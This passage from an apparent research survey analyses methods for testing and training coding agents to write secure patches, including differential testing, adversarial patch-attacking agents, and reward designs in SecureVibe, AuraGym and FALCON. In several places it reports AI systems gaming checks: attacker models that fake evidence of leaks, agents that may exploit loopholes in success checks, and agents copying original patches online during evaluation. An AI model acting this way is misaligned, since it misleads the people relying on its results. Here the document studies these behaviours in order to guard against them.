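An evaluation can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences instead of waiting for an error. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DEEPDIFF*, tried this on patches for memory errors in C and C++ projects. They assumed that a good security patch changes behavior only on the crashing input. Their method records the values that the patched function writes while it runs, and flags the patch if those values differ from the old version's on any input that the old version handled without crashing.

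The evaluation used 385 patches that all stopped the original crash. The developers' patches and equivalents to them made up 134 of these. The other 251 were wrong patches made by altering the developers' code, for example by reversing a condition or moving a limit by one. The table compares ways of choosing the inputs, along with a version in which a model predicts differences without running anything.

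| Method | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs made by altering the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Inputs a model wrote from the patch and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Inputs based on a model's predicted differences for that patch | 64% | 18% |
| Inputs based on predicted differences for all patches | 71% | 30% |
| A model's predictions alone | 79% | 19% |

Random alteration did badly, which is another reason not to expect much from simple fuzzing. Predictions alone caught more wrong patches than any other method, but they don't come with a confirmed example. When Sarker and Lahiri turned the predictions into harmless inputs and ran them, about 65% produced a real difference.

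Most of what the method found was broken functionality. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and counting only new memory errors and failed builds, without comparing the results, caught just 6% of the wrong patches. New memory errors are the closest thing in this experiment to a security regression, so the 64% is weak evidence of how many regressions a comparison would find.

The false alarms would also be much worse on ordinary issues. Even in security fixes, developers sometimes change behaviour on purpose, and only 29% of the false alarms came from faults in the comparison itself. Ordinary bug fixes are usually meant to change the program's behaviour. A comparison of the two versions of `read_attachment` would flag `2026/minutes.txt`, where the change was requested, as well as `../secrets.txt`.

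A difference in behaviour should therefore not be penalised by itself, but it is worth investigating. A comparison could list inputs that the old code refused and the new code accepts, and a rule about which files the function may return would then separate security regressions from legitimate changes. The comparison also has to cover the right outputs. If it checked only return values, it would miss the timing leak in Django's `verify_password()`, because both versions return the same answer.

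### A second agent that attacks the patch

The most flexible option is to have another agent attack the patch. The agent can read the change, guess what the author overlooked and write an attack for that particular code. A script can then run the attack on the old and new versions and count it only if it fails on the old one and succeeds on the new one, so nobody has to trust the agent's claim. This also filters out flaws that existed before the patch. Somebody still has to define what counts as a successful attack, since the agent could otherwise present any new behaviour as an exploit.

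The judge in the *AuraForge* study gives some idea of how well this might work. In an earlier trial on 17 cases with known answers, it got 16 right. In one of the two rulings that Wang and colleagues later overturned, the judge tried several malicious addresses on a solution for nodemailer, an email library, and declared it secure. All the addresses had a closing quotation mark directly before the @ sign, but the attack worked when there was a space between them.

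An agent attacking an ordinary bug fix would not know which vulnerability to look for, as that judge did. The CWE-bench results are more encouraging because the best agents usually repaired flaws that nobody had pointed out to them, although those flaws were certainly present. If 1% of working patches are vulnerable, an attacking agent would have to examine about 100 patches for each one it could break. An agent trained to find exploits might also learn to pass the success check by exploiting loopholes in it.

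The computation needed to attack each patch is a serious obstacle. The successful attempts that Wang and colleagues collected took 42 to 47 turns on average, so an attacker that worked equally long would roughly double the number of turns for each patch it examined. Attacking only the patches that pass the functional tests would save some turns. Attacking a random sample would too, but many vulnerable patches would then go unpenalized. Model providers may also refuse requests to write exploits, as some did during the CWE-bench repairs.

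Researchers could test all four methods on real regressions, such as the memory errors in *SecureVibeBench* or the Mozilla bug fixes that Braz and colleagues studied. They could give each method the code before and after the change that introduced the flaw, withhold the flaw's description, and record how often the method finds it and how much it costs to run. Running the methods on harmless bug fixes from the same projects would give the false-alarm rate.

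## Training agents with security tests in the reward

Two studies from 2026 trained agents on repository tasks that come with both functional and security tests. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues included the security tests in a reinforcement-learning reward. In *AuraForge*, Wang and colleagues used them to choose which recorded runs a small model should imitate. Both methods increased the number of secure solutions the agents wrote, but also the number of working solutions overall. On repository tasks, at least half of the trained agents' working solutions are still insecure.

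### SecureVibe's supervised stage

Wang, Peng and colleagues first read agents' runs and found that an insecure agent was less than half as likely as a secure one to plan and test effectively for a task's hidden risk. Their training therefore covers planning and testing as well as coding.

In the first stage, the model Qwen 3.5 35B learns to reproduce successful runs by MiniMax M2.7, an open model with 230 billion parameters. MiniMax attempted 240 tasks 20 times each. Of these, 100 came from PatchEval-Gen, a set of feature requests for real repositories built with the SusVibes method, and 140 from AutoBaxBench, where the agent writes a small web server from a specification. There were four kinds of exercise:

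| Exercise | What the agent receives | Runs kept for training |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | The request and a general security reminder | Those that pass the functional and security tests |
| Coding with a warning | The request and a description of the vulnerability | Those that pass the functional and security tests |
| Planning | The request and a list of CWE types | Those that pick the right type |
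| Writing a security test | The true CWE type | Those whose test tells the secure version from the vulnerable one |

### The graded reward

Reinforcement learning follows, on the remaining 100 PatchEval-Gen and 420 AutoBaxBench tasks. The reward has five main levels:

| Outcome of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes the functional and security tests | 1 |
| Passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
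| Fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| The patch can't be applied | −0.75 |
| Invalid submission | −1 |

A patch that stops the attack but breaks the feature gets −0.5, so an agent isn't rewarded for deleting the risky code. Working but insecure code gets partial credit of 0.5. Whether that encourages or discourages such code depends on the other attempts in the group. The next table applies the advantage formula to four invented groups of eight attempts.

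| Group of eight attempts | Advantage if secure | Advantage if working but insecure | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 secure, 5 insecure, 2 failing | +1.39 | +0.38 | −1.64 |
| 1 secure, 7 insecure | +2.65 | −0.38 | none in group |
| 5 insecure, 3 failing | none in group | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 8 insecure | none in group | no signal | none in group |

In the first group, the mean reward is 0.3125, so an insecure patch with a reward of 0.5 is above average and training makes it more likely. The secure attempt has a larger advantage than any single insecure one, but the five insecure attempts have a larger total advantage (1.89 against 1.39). In the second group, no attempt fails, so the mean rises to 0.5625 and the same insecure patch is below average.

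A secure attempt receives 0.5 more reward than an insecure working patch, and an ordinary failure receives 1 less, so one failure offsets two secure attempts. In general, training reinforces insecure working patches whenever the group has fewer than twice as many secure attempts as failures.

The same reward therefore becomes stricter as agents improve. At the average rates on SusVibes, it would still favour insecure patches from GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails 15.6% of the tasks and solves 21.5% securely, but would discourage insecure patches from Claude Fable 5.1, which fails 12.8% and solves 37.4% securely. These averages hide differences between tasks, but they show that a weak agent mostly learns to make its code work.

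The third group is the most worrying because the security tests have no effect on its advantages. None of its attempts is secure, and the formula removes differences in scale, so the advantages are exactly those of a reward based on functional tests alone.

Such groups are probably common. About 15% of the attempts on PatchEval-Gen earned the full reward during training, compared with about 30% on AutoBaxBench. Wang, Peng and colleagues list four attempts per task in the settings for this stage. If every PatchEval-Gen attempt had a 15% chance of success, 52% of groups of four would contain no secure attempt, as would 27% of groups of eight. The real shares are likely higher because the successes cluster on the easier tasks.

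### How much working code the reward will give up

Adding a security check to a patch can break the feature. Suppose an agent has a working but insecure patch, and adding a check would raise the reward by 0.5 if it made the patch secure but lower it by 1 if it broke the feature. Adding the check raises the expected reward only if it is more than twice as likely to secure the patch as to break the feature.

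In a prompting experiment on SusVibes by Zhao and colleagues, the agent gained 5 secure solutions but lost 13 working ones when it chose relevant CWE types before coding. Under SecureVibe's reward, its average score over the 186 tasks would have dropped from 0.13 to 0.07. Reinforcement learning with that reward would have discouraged the agent from choosing CWE types first, even though doing so produced more secure code.

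Lowering the reward for insecure working code from 0.5 to 0.25 would give the two risks equal weight. Lowering it to −0.5 would remove the incentive to keep insecure code, but a weak agent would then rarely earn any reward, and most of its groups would provide no signal. SecureVibe reports results for one setting of these values, so it doesn't show which balance works best.

### Using hints when secure attempts are rare

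The alternative second stage, hint-guided training, handles groups with no secure attempt. The agent first attempts the task without help, and then the same model acts as its own teacher by rereading the attempt alongside a detailed hint about the vulnerability.

In the `read_attachment` example, the hint might be that a request for `../secrets.txt` must fail. Given this hint, the teacher would assign a lower probability to a patch that only adds a slash and a higher one to code that checks the full path. Training moves the agent's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token, and combines this with the graded reward. The agent never receives the hint, but it can learn from the teacher's probabilities even if all eight attempts earn the same reward.

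The cost is that somebody must already know the flaw to write the hint.

### Results on the training benchmarks

The table shows each version's average over three runs, with the spread.

| Version | PatchEval-Gen FuncPass | PatchEval-Gen SecPass | AutoBaxBench FuncPass | AutoBaxBench SecPass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 3.5 35B | 58.3 ± 4.0 | 13.3 ± 1.5 | 33.7 ± 0.1 | 18.5 ± 1.0 |
| After the supervised stage | 62.0 ± 1.0 | 12.7 ± 1.2 | 47.7 ± 2.7 | 32.2 ± 2.0 |
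| Then reinforcement learning | 60.7 ± 3.5 | 14.0 ± 1.0 | 51.0 ± 0.8 | 33.9 ± 0.7 |
| Or then hint-guided training | 60.0 ± 2.7 | 15.3 ± 0.6 | 46.8 ± 0.6 | 32.9 ± 0.5 |

Most of the improvement on AutoBaxBench came from the supervised stage. This stage seems to have improved security separately from functionality, since the share of working solutions that were insecure fell from 45% to 32%. But it did not improve security on PatchEval-Gen, where the agent edits real repositories. Two simpler mixtures of training runs did even worse there, with SecPass scores of 9.3 and 10.0, although every coding run used for training had passed its security tests.

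Reinforcement learning added 1.3 points of SecPass on PatchEval-Gen and 1.7 on AutoBaxBench. Both gains are about the size of the spread between runs. On AutoBaxBench, it raised FuncPass by more than SecPass, so the share of working solutions that were insecure rose from 32% to 33%. This fits the reward, which mainly encourages working code while failures are common.

Even these small gains may overstate the method's benefit. Wang, Peng and colleagues call the tasks in this table held out, but they can only have been held out from the supervised stage. The two datasets have 200 and 560 tasks, and the supervised stage used 100 and 140 of them. The remaining 100 and 420 must therefore have been used both in the second stage and for the results in the table.

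### Results on new benchmarks

BaxBench and SusVibes are a better test because the agent didn't train on them. BaxBench resembles AutoBaxBench but uses different specifications. The researchers also ran SWE-bench Verified to see whether security training makes the agent worse at fixing ordinary bugs.

| Version | BaxBench FuncPass | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 3.5 35B | 32.9 ± 2.9 | 60.9 ± 1.5 |
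| After the supervised stage | 36.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 1.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 41.1 ± 0.8 | 63.4 ± 0.2 |
| Or then hint-guided training | 38.3 ± 2.9 | 64.7 ± 0.7 |

Of the training methods, reinforcement learning did best on BaxBench, raising SecPass by 6.9 points and FuncPass by 8.2 points over the original model. The share of tasks with a working but insecure solution therefore grew by about 1.3 points. Hint-guided training did best on SusVibes. Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how often attempts earn the full reward, since SusVibes resembles PatchEval-Gen, the training set where secure attempts were rare.

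They also looked separately at tasks involving CWE types absent from the training data. The table shows their percentages converted to numbers of solutions.

| Version | SusVibes, 78 tasks: working | Of these, secure | BaxBench, 140 tasks: working | Of these, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 6 (38%) | 44 | 15 (34%) |
| After the supervised stage | 24 | 10 (42%) | 47 | 19 (40%) |
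| Then reinforcement learning | 26 | 12 (46%) | 55 | 25 (45%) |
| Or then hint-guided training | 30 | 15 (50%) | 56 | 19 (34%) |

On the SusVibes tasks, hint-guided training added nine secure solutions and five insecure ones. The security gain is statistically significant (p = 0.012), while for reinforcement learning the researchers report significance only for the functional gain (p = 0.041). On BaxBench, hint-guided training added one more working solution than reinforcement learning did, but most of the solutions it added were insecure.

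"Unseen" is a fairly weak condition here, because it requires only that the exact CWE number be missing from the training data. Unrestricted file upload (CWE-434) counts as unseen on BaxBench, but it is closely related to path traversal, which is in the training data. The hints for path traversal were especially explicit, covering parent directories, symbolic links and file names. Hint-guided training did better than reinforcement learning on both vulnerability types.

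Copying could also affect the SusVibes results. The agent often looked for the original patches online, so the researchers prohibited retrieval through git during evaluation. The *AuraForge* audit of SusVibes runs showed that this may not have been enough if the prohibition was only an instruction.

*PRECEPT* (2026) suggests another reason why gains on short tasks may not carry over to repositories. It gave OpenAI's Codex agent written security principles distilled from earlier attempts, without changing the model. Across the conditions tested, 81.3% to 98.5% of the agent's working code was secure on SeCodePLT, a set of short tasks. On 184 SusVibes tasks, the share was only 10.5% to 13.5%, and no set of principles was significantly better than no guidance. When the system built its principles from repository tasks, 98% of its security findings each concerned only one task, compared with 70%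 on SeCodePLT. If most mistakes depend on one project's code, a lesson from one task will rarely help with the next. The experiment could detect only large effects, though, and reinforcement learning may teach habits that written principles don't.

### AuraGym uses the tests as a filter

AuraGym's results come from supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with these tests to future work, so the study doesn't test a reward directly.

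The researchers had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempt the 679 tasks and kept only the runs that passed both the functional and the security tests, which left 594 runs covering 300 tasks. On 89 of those 300 tasks, the model succeeded only when the prompt included a hint about the vulnerability. The researchers deleted the hints, then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the runs for three passes through the data, so that it would learn to write the secure solution from the plain request.

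For comparison, they trained another copy on runs selected with the developers' security tests instead of AuraForge's. They tested all versions on SusVibes and on a new set of 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks. The table shows the scores converted to numbers of solutions.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | SusVibes, 186 tasks: working | Of these, secure | JavaScript and TypeScript, 82 tasks: working | Of these, secure |
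|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Runs selected with developers' tests | 41 | 9 | 27 | 5 |
| Runs selected with AuraForge's tests | 52 | 11 | 30 | 7 |

Training with AuraForge's tests raised FuncPass by an average of 19.7 points and SecPass by 6.2 across the two benchmarks. Training with the developers' tests raised them by 14.9 and 4.4 points.

With AuraForge's tests, the share of tasks with working but insecure code (FuncPass minus SecPass) also rose, by about 13.6 points on average. In the pooled counts, the trained model produced 14 more secure solutions and 34 more insecure ones, but the insecure share of working solutions fell from 88% (30 of 34) to 78% (64 of 82).

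This can happen even though no run in the training data had failed its security tests, because imitation teaches everything in a run, including how to search a repository, edit files and check that the code works. Those skills help on every task, while the specific protection a run adds may help only on similar tasks. The filter also removes insecure runs instead of penalizing them, so the model never learns to tell an insecure solution from a secure one.

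Whether the increase is harmful depends on whether a project runs security tests before merging. If it accepts any patch that passes its functional tests, the trained model will give it more than twice as many vulnerable features as the original, along with a larger number of secure ones. A project that also runs security tests would reject most of the vulnerable patches and benefit from the additional secure ones.

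The two kinds of test differ much less clearly in their training results than in their false-alarm rates. The model trained with AuraForge's tests produced 18 secure solutions in total and the model trained with the developers' tests produced 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developers' tests were also available for only 431 tasks, against 679 for AuraForge's, so the second model had fewer tasks to learn from. The share of working solutions that were insecure was almost the same for both models (78% and 79%). Better tests may well produce better training, but showing this would require the same tasks and the same number of runs for both models.

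### The missing control

Neither study trained a model on the same tasks with only functional tests in the reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain in SecPass comes from the security tests and how much comes from the model writing more code that works.

In AuraGym, better functional skills could explain the trained model's whole gain in secure solutions, from 4 to 18. The original model produced 34 working solutions, of which 4 (12%) were secure. At that rate, roughly 10 of the trained model's 82 working solutions would have been secure, so the actual count of 18 suggests an effect of security training. However, because the original rate is based on only 34 solutions, its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 27%, which includes the trained model's rate of 22%.

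The control would take little extra work because Wang and colleagues already have DeepSeek's runs and their test results. They could train a third model on 594 runs that passed the functional tests, chosen without looking at the security results. The equivalent for SecureVibe would be to repeat the second stage with a reward of 1 for every working patch. Both controls would also show whether functional-only training makes repository agents less secure, as it did for the short database programs in the study by Yao and colleagues.

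The same gap makes the SWE-bench Verified result hard to interpret. The supervised stage raised SecureVibe's score by 4.1 points, and the paper concludes that security planning and testing strengthen general coding. But the runs SecureVibe learned to imitate came from MiniMax M2.7, which scores 73.8% on that benchmark. Imitating a stronger model's runs might have helped just as much without the security exercises. The result does show that this training needn't damage ordinary bug fixing.

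### Ordinary bug fixes

SWE-bench Verified is also the only benchmark on which either study tested a trained agent on ordinary issues. The researchers report how many issues the agent resolved, but not whether its patches introduced vulnerabilities. They found that successful patches more often changed a single file and left tests and documentation alone. Whether smaller patches are also safer remains untested.

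Scanning these patches would be easy, but at the scan's rate of about 0.5%, 500 patches would contain only two or three confirmed vulnerabilities, too few to detect a change after training. A more sensitive test would use bug fixes close to an existing protection, like the one in `read_attachment`, and attack each patch. That would also show whether an agent trained to add protections to new features keeps existing ones when it fixes bugs.

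### Attacks written during training

Fixed security tests exist for only a small fraction of tasks. Le and colleagues avoid this limit by having a model write new attacks for each program. Each attack is a script that calls the program with hostile input but doesn't include the correct output. A separate part of their system, FALCON, runs the script and checks what happened, for example whether the program executed an attacker's command.

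The attacking model can write a script that produces false evidence, for instance by opening a secret file itself and then reporting a leak. FALCON rejects such scripts, as well as scripts that replace the function they are supposed to attack. On SusVibes, these checks rejected 11.4% of the scripts.

For reinforcement learning, the security score drops to 0 only if the program crashes with a memory error or one of 21 fixed detectors flags a successful attack. Uncertain results get the full score, as do programs that no valid attack reached. Le and colleagues accept more missed vulnerabilities to avoid false alarms, because false alarms would push the model towards overcautious code that doesn't work.

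They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. At both sizes, training with the attack-based reward produced more solutions that worked and were secure on separate tests than training with Yao and colleagues' static detector or a learned security score. Adding either one to the attack-based reward improved the results further. However, the models wrote code from prompts and did not work as agents in repositories.

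A related experiment shows why the choice of signal matters. GPT-5.4 mini revised its solutions to the CWEval tasks over five rounds, using feedback from one signal at a time. The table compares the improvement measured by each signal with the improvement on hidden functional and security tests, both in percentage points.

| Feedback | Improvement according to the signal | Improvement on the hidden tests |
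|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| A model judge reading the code | 16.0 | 0 |
| Security tests written by a model | 11.8 | −1.7 |

The last row seems to conflict with *AuraForge*, where model-written tests were more accurate than the developers' own. This is probably because *AuraForge* had a vulnerable and a fixed version to check its tests against, while the attacker in this experiment had to guess the right output. Ordinary bug fixes are closer to the attacker's situation.

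In repository agents, Le and colleagues used FALCON only to request repairs before the agent submitted its patch. On SusVibes, this raised SecPass by 3 to 5 points and FuncPass by 1 to 3 points for four models. The share of tasks with working but insecure code fell by 2 to 3 points, whereas AuraGym's training did not reduce it. Each task takes up to five rounds of attack and repair, which do not train the underlying model.

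A full reward of 1 means only that a patch survived the attacks in the tests. Attacking the patch again would also address this weakness. In *P2Patch* (Tayebi, 2026), a study of vulnerability repair, an agent attacked each patch again after it had blocked the original exploit. Across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the agent found a different working exploit for the same vulnerability in 41% of runs. The final patch then had to block each new exploit as well. A training environment could add tests in the same way, but attempts at a task would be comparable only if they all faced the same tests.
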